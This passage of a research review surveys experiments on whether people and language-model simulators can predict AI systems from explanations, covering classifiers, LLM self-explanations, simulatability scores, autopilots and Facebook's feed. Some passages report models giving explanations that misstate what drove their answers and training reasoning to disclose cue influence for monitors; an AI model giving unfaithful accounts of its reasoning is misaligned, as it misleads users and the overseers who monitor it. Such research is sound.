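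The average participant saw the model's verdict on about 225 different texts, but every group still guessed only between 53 and 61 percent of verdicts correctly, and no explanation made a significant difference. Participants may have learned almost nothing about how to predict the models. Someone who judges 60 percent of reviews correctly will agree 58 percent of the time with a model that judges 90 percent correctly, if their mistakes are unrelated. So participants could have predicted BERT's verdicts about this well just by judging the reviews themselves.

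Even the linear model was hard to predict. People who saw its weights in training correctly predicted 54.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 53.1 percent for people who didn't. The weights did help people flip verdicts by editing while they could see them. In training, that group flipped 37 percent of verdicts, compared with 8 percent for the control group. In the tests, without highlights, the two groups flipped 16 and 15 percent.

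### A surrogate that people could remember

Arora and colleagues also tried a global surrogate for BERT. They downloaded 13,700 more hotel reviews, ran BERT on them and trained a linear model to reproduce its classifications. The linear model matched BERT on 88 percent of the downloaded reviews, which may overstate its fidelity on new reviews if that figure includes reviews it was trained on. One group of participants saw the linear model's weights as highlights. Another group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

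| Shown in training | BERT's verdicts flipped in tests | BERT's verdicts guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12.4% | 57.1% |
| LIME | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.6% | 56.6% |
| Imitator's weights | 21.3% | 60.5% |
| Imitator's weights and word list | 31.6% | 55.7% |

Integrated gradients is a local method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a blank text to the real one. Neither it nor LIME helped in the tests. Seeing the imitator's weights alone may have helped, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who also saw the word list flipped a larger share of verdicts than the control group, by about 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points.

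This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that people can internalize a surrogate fitted to a complex system and put it to use. Participants were not shown the list or the highlights during the tests, yet 18 percent of the words they inserted came from the list, about the same share as in training. Some may have written the words down, which is hard to rule out in an online study, but even then they had learned how to use them.

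The group with the word list was much better than the others at changing BERT's verdicts, but no better at predicting them. A likely reason is that participants had learned only a small part of the surrogate, which was enough to change a verdict but not to predict one. To push a verdict towards "genuine", a person needs to know only a few words and the direction in which each one pushes. To predict a verdict, they have to weigh all the words in a review against one another, and a list of 40 words without weights isn't enough for that.

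The experiment doesn't show that the word list had to come from a model trained to imitate BERT. A linear model trained on the reviews' true labels might have produced a similar list, but no group received such a list. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a global surrogate from the effect of a short list. LIME's highlights differed from the word list in both respects, since they described one review at a time and left people to work out the general pattern. People in the LIME group did act on the highlights, as 67 percent of the first words they replaced were among the fifth of words with the strongest highlighting. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by the other methods.

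### Pictures that show where but not what

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which 1,150 online participants predicted the outputs of image classifiers. The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Some participants studied the examples with heat maps and others without, so practice could not inflate the results as it could if everyone had taken the test twice. Nobody saw a heat map during the tests.

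They score an explanation method by its utility:

utility = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them).

Accuracy here means agreement with the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Each person went through three rounds of training and testing, and the final score summarises all three. In the first round with a method called GradCAM, for example, people who had seen heat maps correctly predicted 77.6 percent of the classifier's outputs, compared with 55.7 percent for people who had not seen them, a ratio of 1.39. GradCAM's score over the three rounds was 1.34.

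Colin and colleagues also included a placebo. One group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in each picture, whether or not it had affected the classifier. If an explanation helped only because it made people look harder, this map should have helped too. Its scores were close to 1 in all three settings:

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
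| Range for six explanation methods | 1.06 to 1.34 | 1.05 to 1.13 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first setting, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, as in the well-known LIME example. In the second, it sorted leaves into types that non-experts find very hard to tell apart. The third used ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and the classifier had got half of them wrong. All six methods helped people predict the classifier on the wolves and huskies and on the leaves, but none helped on ImageNet. GradCAM scored highest on the wolves and huskies and lowest on ImageNet, so a method's success with one classifier is a poor guide to its success with another.

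The dog classifier has a very short surrogate, "snow means wolf", which a viewer can almost read off a heat map that colours the snow. The ImageNet classifier's mistakes probably have no such single cause. Even when a map colours the right region, such as an animal's head, the viewer still has to work out whether the classifier responded to its shape, colour or texture. Colin and colleagues found that measures of the maps' complexity, and of how hard it was to identify *what* had driven the output, predicted these failures better than measures of faithfulness did.

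Faithfulness here means roughly that the coloured pixels affect the classifier's output. Researchers usually measure it by removing those pixels and checking how far the classifier's score falls. This measure is easy to compute because it requires no participants, but it did not predict which maps would help people. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods involve people.

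### When prediction tests mislead

All these experiments tell participants to pay attention to the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that people at work have other things to think about and often avoid that effort. A test in which people predict a system may therefore be a poor proxy for one in which they use it to make decisions.

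To compare the two, they showed people 24 pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75 percent of the time. It gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four other meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. The list was sometimes wrong. For example, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

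In the prediction task, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted and preferred the explanations that used similar meals. In the decision task, different participants did not know the fat content and made their own decisions with the AI's advice. They trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients, but they noticed the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar meals. A company that chose the explanations its users preferred would therefore have picked the kind that left more mistakes unnoticed.

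This is clear evidence that preferences in a prediction task may not carry over to real use. It is weaker evidence about prediction scores, because only what people liked and trusted reversed. The simulated AI also followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can learn to predict a real network. But the finding agrees with the experiments on apartment prices, in which the people who were best at predicting a model did not use its advice any better.

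### Predicting when a system will be right

People who use a question-answering system often care more about whether its answer will be right than about what it will say. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tested a way to help people judge whether an answer is right. They trained T5, a small language model by today's standards, to answer questions that take more than one step. One question asks for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded a certain company. It breaks down into "Who is the businessman?" and "Who is his mother?" Xie and colleagues asked T5 such sub-questions separately and showed people its answers.

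The 50 participants judged 100 questions, of which T5 had answered exactly half correctly. Those who saw only the question and T5's answer judged correctly 58.2 percent of the time. Adding the sub-questions and T5's answers to them raised this to 63.5 percent, a statistically significant gain. The sub-questions alone did not help, so the useful information was in T5's answers to them. T5 got 85 percent of sub-questions right when its main answer was right and 64 percent when its main answer was wrong. In effect, people were using a few extra trial runs of the target itself. These runs help modestly, but unlike a badly fitted surrogate, they can't mislead people about what the target does on those inputs.

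Nobody can run trials on every question they might want to ask a chatbot. Most users see it answer a few questions and form an opinion about what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function and write it as

b(x | x′, f),

which is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′. It is a mental model of a limited kind, since it predicts whether the answer will be right but not what it will be.

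Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments across 79 tasks, from law and medicine to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers had a program learn which pairs were likely to change people's minds and included more of those.

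People's generalisations followed regular patterns. Given two new pairs of questions, one that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, a BERT model trained on these judgments ranked them correctly about 81 percent of the time. BERT estimated that people change their minds more often after seeing a wrong answer (46 percent) than a right one (32 percent). Someone who sees a model fail an easy question doubts that it can answer a hard one, but learns little from seeing it get the easy question right.

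### Why a better model can serve people worse

These generalisations work well for people, whose abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. A student who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that break this pattern. Model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. B is the better model because it can answer everything A can and more.

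Suppose a user tries both models. She correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but after seeing B solve a multivariable problem, she wrongly concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she gives A only arithmetic, all its answers will be right. If she gives B equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, a third of its answers will be wrong. She is better off with A, the weaker model, because she can tell where it will fail.

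To find out whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them, from small open models to GPT-4, on pairs of questions. They scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's results. If y is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Someone who relies on a model whenever they think it is more than 50 percent likely to be right has α = 1, and someone who requires 99 percent has α = 99. Vafa and colleagues average the scores and divide by the highest possible average, so perfect foresight scores 1.

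GPT-4 scored best at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) but worst at the 99 percent threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The example of the two calculus models shows that this can happen, but the measurements are weaker evidence that it did. The gap between best and worst at the 99 percent threshold is small, at 0.013 based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 still ranked first at 90 percent. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. Scores of 0.38 and 0.39 mean that people would have given those questions slightly more than a 60 percent chance of a right answer, whichever model was answering. Because the score is divided by the highest possible average,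 making fewer mistakes barely raises it. GPT-4 could therefore have the lowest score and still give a cautious user fewer wrong answers than Alpaca.

The scores show that people were poor at foreseeing the errors of all eight models, and no better with the most capable one. This finding depends on estimates, because the beliefs in the comparison came from BERT's imitation of the survey answers, not from people who had seen these models at work. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones make different mistakes, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as they got used to language models.

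### Explanations that a model writes about itself

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The explanation could help them predict the model's behaviour even if it does not describe what happened inside the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe a test of this called counterfactual simulation. A person sees a question x, the model's answer and its explanation e, and from these forms a mental model hₑ. For a new question x′, hₑ(x′) is the answer the person expects from the model, or ⊥ if the explanation gives them no basis for an expectation.

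Suppose a model answers that a vegetarian wouldn't eat a ham sandwich "because ham is meat and vegetarians don't eat meat". A reader will expect the same answer about a beef burger, but has no basis for predicting the answer about honey. Chen and colleagues want explanations to be general, meaning that they support predictions about other questions, and precise, meaning that those predictions match the model's answers. If the model then answers that a vegetarian would eat the burger, its explanation was misleading, however sensible it sounded. An explanation of only "because of the ham" would be less general. Measuring generality separately matters because people can decline to predict, so a narrow explanation could score well on precision even if people couldn't use it to predict most of the model's answers.

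In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used this approach and added Hase and Bansal's baseline without explanations. They asked models yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then made predictions with GPT-4's explanation as well. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning, and others were justifications GPT-4 wrote after answering.

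People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With 100 questions for each of seven kinds of follow-up, the gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

The score depended far more on the kind of follow-up than on the explanation:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
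|---|---|---|
| Changes "all" to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reverses an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |

Many of the easier follow-ups differ little from the original question, and participants often succeeded by expecting the same answer again. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, they did worse than chance, even with the explanation. A researcher could make GPT-4 look predictable or unpredictable just by choosing the follow-ups. Hong and Roth write in their summary that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and model judges, but people's scores hardly changed on the three kinds of follow-up written by language models.

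The participants also wrote down how they reached their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question, but they helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned. Sometimes they made predictions worse. One participant predicted correctly at first, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed to a wrong answer.

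Hase and Bansal found in 2020 that people's impression of an explanation is a poor guide to how much it helps them predict a system's behavior. The 2026 study found the same for explanations written by the system being predicted. Its volunteers predicted only GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so it does not add human evidence about newer systems.

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to language models acting as judges, on a larger set of questions. Explanations raised the stronger judge's score by about 15 percentage points and the weaker judge's by about 31. Part of this gain may have come from the judges answering more often, because they, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time.

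## Language models in place of human predictors

Hase and Bansal's study was too small to detect modest gains from explanations. Larger studies of people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model, called a machine simulator or simply a simulator, to predict the target's outputs instead. They usually have the simulator make each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and attribute any improvement to the explanation. They can collect hundreds of thousands of predictions. But a simulator can do well without using the explanation, and people may not be able to do what it does.

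### From trained programs to language models

An early method, SimEvals, used machine-learning programs other than language models. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate program for each kind of explanation they wanted to test. To imitate Hase and Bansal's forward test, they gave the program many people's details, each with the target's output and an explanation of it. The program then had to predict outputs for new people from their details and the explanations. Its accuracy indicated how much useful information the explanations contained.

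In another task, the program predicted whether raising one feature would raise the target's output. The examples came from many different targets, so the program could not memorise the behaviour of a single target and had to learn to use the explanations. In a third task, it judged whether the target's training data contained a systematic error.

Chen and colleagues compared the programs with people, using earlier studies and a new one. When the programs did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people did too. But the programs lack human biases, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the programs' scores as forecasts of human scores. They recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people. The programs also received an explanation of each test case, which could reveal the output.

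A SimEvals program has to learn from examples how to use each kind of explanation, but a language model can read a written explanation without such training. ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark by Mills, Su and colleagues, uses a language model as the predictor to test whether explanations make other language models easier to predict. By 2026, several groups were using simulators to test the explanations that language models write about themselves.

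### How much of the gap an explanation closes

Suppose a simulator predicts 70 percent of a target's answers correctly without explanations and 76 percent with them. It gains six points out of a possible 30, so the explanations close a fifth of the remaining gap. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this fraction the normalised simulatability gain:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.2.

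Explanations can be scored by the fraction of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy that they close. This fraction is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help and negative if they mislead. A six-point rise from 90 to 96 percent closes 60 percent of the gap. When the baseline is very high, a few predictions can change the fraction a lot, so it is best to report the gain in points as well.

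No simulator can perfectly predict an inconsistent target. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. Mayne and colleagues measured this by running two targets many times and calculating the score of an ideal simulator that always predicts the target's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, real simulators scored 71 percent without explanations and 81 percent with them, while the ideal simulator would score about 94. The explanations added about 10 of the 29 missing points, and perfect knowledge of the model's habits would add another 12. The last six or so are out of reach because the model is inconsistent.

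### Patients who differ in two details

Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. These target models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each changed input was another real record that differed from the original in at most two details, so the simulators were never given impossible combinations of details.

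Explanations helped with all 18 targets. The gains, averaged over five simulators, were between 3.8 and 10.8 points, or 11 to 37 percent of the gap. They depended heavily on the simulator:

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
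| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Mayne and colleagues point out that the two strongest simulators had less room to improve, but these two also closed a smaller share of the gap. Inconsistent answers account for more of their remaining errors, and the two simulators may also have inferred some of the explanations' content on their own.

Some of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too many changes when they had no explanations. When the target repeated its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without explanations and 20 percent with them. A simulator that predicted the same answer more often might have improved somewhat without any explanation, although Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with a different baseline.

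They also tested whether an explanation reveals anything about the particular model that wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9 percent of the gap, and the replacements closed 31.7 percent. For the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically clear, but the replacements still produced about nine tenths of the gain. The simulators seem to have learned mainly what a capable model would treat as relevant to the question, and only a little about the target model.

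The explanations also failed badly in some cases, which the averages don't show. They closed 43 percent of the gap on the diabetes data but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Depending on the target, 6 to 15 percent of explanations left all five simulators with the wrong prediction.

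### When the explanation covers the next question

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' written explanations of their own answers with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the open model's answer.

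| Shown to the simulator | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification written after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The reworded attributions were more fluent than the fixed template that reported the most influential sentence, but they helped much less.

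The large gain from step-by-step reasoning may be due in large part to the choice of follow-up questions, because a model's reasoning about a passage may also cover the subject of the next question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the target reasons that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. Without learning anything else about the target, the simulator could conclude that it would decline to answer. Llama's reasoning also added an average of 18.2 points when the simulator was predicting the other two models, compared with 24.0 when it was predicting Llama. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the model.

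Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models. Explanations written for users helped simulators more than the models' full reasoning, which was about five times as long. The difference in changed inputs could explain this. A simulator that predicts a verdict on a new patient is given all the patient's details and has to predict only how the target weighs them, so a short list of the important factors is more useful than a long record of the target's reasoning.

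### Training models to write reasoning that helps a simulator

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used simulators to improve explanations as well as to test them. They added cues to two-choice questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". A simulator read the target's reasoning and answer, then predicted what the target would have answered without the cue. When the simulator was wrong, the target rewrote its reasoning to state how the cue had affected its answer. Hase and Potts then trained the target on the rewrites that led the simulator to the right prediction. This training allowed the target to keep relying on cues, as long as its reasoning disclosed their influence.

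A simulator that always predicted no change would be right on about 65 percent of general-knowledge questions, because the cues used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on only about 35 percent of them. Hase and Potts therefore used a score that is zero for such a simulator: the square root of the share of influenced answers it correctly identified times the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified. With gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets and by about 35 on general-knowledge questions. On logic questions, the simulator identified 12 percent of influenced answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent.

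Training with more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most, raised accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved even without seeing the reasoning, because training had made the target's answers more consistent. Training produced no gain on general-knowledge questions.

The 35 points and the two points can't be compared directly because the measures differ, but there is a good reason for the general test to be harder. With a cue, the simulator needs only the fact of whether the cue mattered, which the target has learned to report, whereas a new question requires the simulator to apply the target's reasoning to a case the target didn't discuss. The training also barely helped with cues *against* an answer, raising the score from 53 to 57. It seems to have taught the model to report one kind of influence, not to explain itself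 better in general.

### Explanations that mislead strong simulators

Mayne and colleagues' study used ordinary cases of patients and employees, where the obvious reason is often the right one. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour. The researchers ran models 30 times on each prompt, with most prompts taken from real conversations. Another language model then picked out odd responses and edited the prompts to look for the cause.

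For example, when explaining a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the parameters as upper and lower limits.

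The simulators read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. Frequencies were measured over repeated runs because a single response may not be typical of the target. The ineffective edits were hard to recognise as ineffective, because the investigating model had chosen to try each of them.

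Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the findings of such investigations to explain their own behaviour. They then gave the explanations to five simulators, ranging from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help, while those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones predict less well. The trained models confidently proposed specific causes that were often wrong, and the strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone.

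The same explanations can help weak simulators and hurt strong ones. If explanations point to the right prediction 70 percent of the time, a simulator that always follows them will score 70 percent, whether it would have scored 60 or 80 percent without them. In Mayne and colleagues' study, however, even the strongest simulators improved, presumably because the explanations were right more often. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks account for the difference, since unusual mistakes in open-ended conversations are harder to explain than verdicts on tables of data.

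Tools that read the target's internal activity didn't help either. The researchers measured how often a simulator gave a higher probability to an effective edit than to an ineffective one. For Opus 4.8 predicting Gemma, the figure was 81.4 percent without a tool and between 80.8 and 81.2 percent with each of three tools. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. One tool's descriptions of Gemma's activity mentioned many famous streamers. After reading them, a simulator that had leaned towards the right prediction wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference.

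Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. They trained two models of similar size on the same data about the first model, and the second predicted the first's behaviour as well as the first did. This need not contradict Mayne and colleagues, whose outside explainers had no such data about the target model. A model may start out slightly better at describing itself, and another model may catch up by training on enough examples of its behaviour.

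### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

A simulator can ignore the explanation and do the target's task itself. If the target labels short biographies by profession, for example, the simulator can read each biography and choose the profession. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested for this shortcut by having four open simulators predict the outputs of several text classifiers.

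As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the target was right on half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 50 percent. Poché and colleagues also ran a baseline in which the simulator saw a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the target's outputs. It scored above 70 percent on several datasets. On those datasets, it must have given the same wrong label as the target on at least 40 percent of the target's mistakes, perhaps because the same ambiguous texts misled both.

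The simulators' predictions mostly did not depend on what the researchers showed them. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label almost every time, with or without explanations, although the target had got half the reviews wrong. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another linked it to "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both led to the same average score of 71.2 percent. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the target generally lowered their scores.

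Explanations helped more when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This would fit with simulators relying on their own judgment when a task is easy. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove this, since the explanations may have contained little useful information. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may behave differently.

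One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator can't choose a profession directly. But an explanation can then help by revealing which profession each label stands for. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that merely links "Class_0" to the word "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method they tested, even though it contains no information about how the target recognises surgeons.

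A test that uses a simulator can underrate a good explanation because of bypassing or overrate a useless one because of leaked labels. Poché and colleagues recommend including their invented explanation as a baseline, using several simulators, and choosing more cases that the target gets wrong. Hase and Potts took a similar precaution in their general test by keeping only questions on which the simulator and the target disagreed about the right answer.

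### What a simulator's success means for people

When an explanation improves a simulator's predictions and researchers have ruled out leaks, they have shown that the explanation contains useful information and that the simulator can extract it, but not that a person can. The simulator can consult the whole explanation while it predicts, however long it is, whereas a person with a mental model has to remember what matters and apply it later.

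Hong and Roth's paper includes a test that is closer to this. They trained a small model to imitate a target's answers, either with or without the target's explanations, and then tested it on new questions without explanations. Step-by-step reasoning still helped. Attributions had helped GPT-5-mini when it could see the influential sentences, but those gains did not carry over reliably. Even in this test, the small model learned from many training examples, so its results are weak evidence of what a person would retain from reading twenty.

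An explanation that does not help a simulator might help a person who has not already worked out what it says. Opus 4.8, for example, may gain nothing from an explanation because it has worked out the same thing from the conversation. Weaker simulators gain more, but people may not resemble them. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's January study predicted poorly without explanations, yet gained very little from them. Hong and Roth still regard it as an open question how closely simulators' results match human understanding.

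The direct comparisons therefore gave different results. In the SimEvals tests, machines and people benefited from the same explanations, at least where the differences were large, but in the January study the machine benefited much more than the people did. SimEvals used classifiers with fixed kinds of explanation and trained a program for each task, whereas the January study used free text and a general-purpose language model. Agreement between machines and people in one setting is therefore weak evidence of agreement in the other.

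Using a language model in place of human predictors is less of a problem for validity when the intended reader is also a machine. Some developers already use language models to monitor other models' reasoning for problems, and Hase and Potts' test measures almost exactly what such a monitor has to do. The models they trained may be easier for a monitor to check even if no person understands their behavior any better.

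## How people model systems they use or study for longer

Participants in most prediction experiments use a system for an hour or two and never again. An airline pilot may use the same autopilot for thousands of hours, and so has more chances to notice unexpected behavior and much stronger reasons to care about it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, treats interpretability as a match between the user's mental model of a system's behavior and what the system actually does. Studies of long-term users can show where the two differ, but they provide weaker evidence about the causes, because the researchers did not control how much practice each person got and rarely know how well those people could predict the system at the start.

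### Pilots surprised by the autopilot

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can fly a programmed route by itself. The pilot chooses among many modes, some of which follow the whole planned path while others only hold a heading or an altitude. The system also changes mode on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep the airspeed safe when the pilot asks for too steep a climb.

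They first sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots with a complaint may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents they described are more informative than the percentages. In one incident, the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started its descent. Air traffic control had earlier kept it at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. While they worked this out, their speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The automation then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

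Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly a simulated hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown automated cockpits for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when they had to explain or predict what the system does in less familiar situations:

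| What the pilot had to know | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 |
| Which two main mode indications appear during takeoff | 5 |
| The altitude below which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| How the system controls speed when it descends along a planned path | 9 |

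Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the levers forward to takeoff power. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots must also disconnect the automatic throttles, or they will push the levers forward again. Sixteen pilots did not disconnect them. Thirteen of these pilots did not understand how the throttles behave during takeoff. The other three did but failed to apply what they knew, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

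Many of the other errors had similar causes. The pilots knew how to get the results they wanted in normal flight, but not how the modes interact or what makes the system switch between them. In effect, their surrogate was faithful on routine flights, and they had seldom tested it on others. The displays made the surrogate harder to improve. When the researchers simulated the loss of the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, the indicator vanished, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at that display.

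Long use had filled some of the gaps. None of the six trainees knew what the system does when a pilot asks for too steep a climb, while nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. But the two groups differed clearly on only three tasks. Confidence seems to have grown faster than knowledge. In the survey, 67 percent of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft denied that it had modes they didn't understand, compared with 28 percent of those with fewer hours. After the simulated flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Norman's calculator users, by contrast, knew they were unsure and pressed CLEAR again to be safe. A pilot can rely on a few familiar methods for years without meeting a situation that would expose a gap.

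The evidence for overconfidence is indirect, since pilots answered different questions in the survey and in the simulator. Sarter and Woods also chose tasks that earlier pilots had found difficult, so the 16 wrong answers out of 20 don't measure how often pilots mispredict the system on an ordinary flight.

### Facebook users and the hidden filter

Unlike pilots, who know that they are flying with an autopilot, people can use an algorithm every day without knowing it is there. For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 people about Facebook's News Feed, which uses an algorithm to show only some of their friends' posts. All but one used Facebook at least once a day. The questions included whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five people did not know that the feed left anything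 out. With so small a sample, the true share among users could easily have been 15 points higher or lower. The study also dates from 2013, according to Social Science Space, so it is weak evidence of how many people know about the filter today.

These 25 people did not know that Facebook filtered their feed, so when they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. A few also believed that a friend had left Facebook, and others thought that a friend did not feel close enough to share posts with them. When the researchers showed them all their friends' posts beside the ones Facebook had selected, seven found that friends they had thought never posted did so after all.

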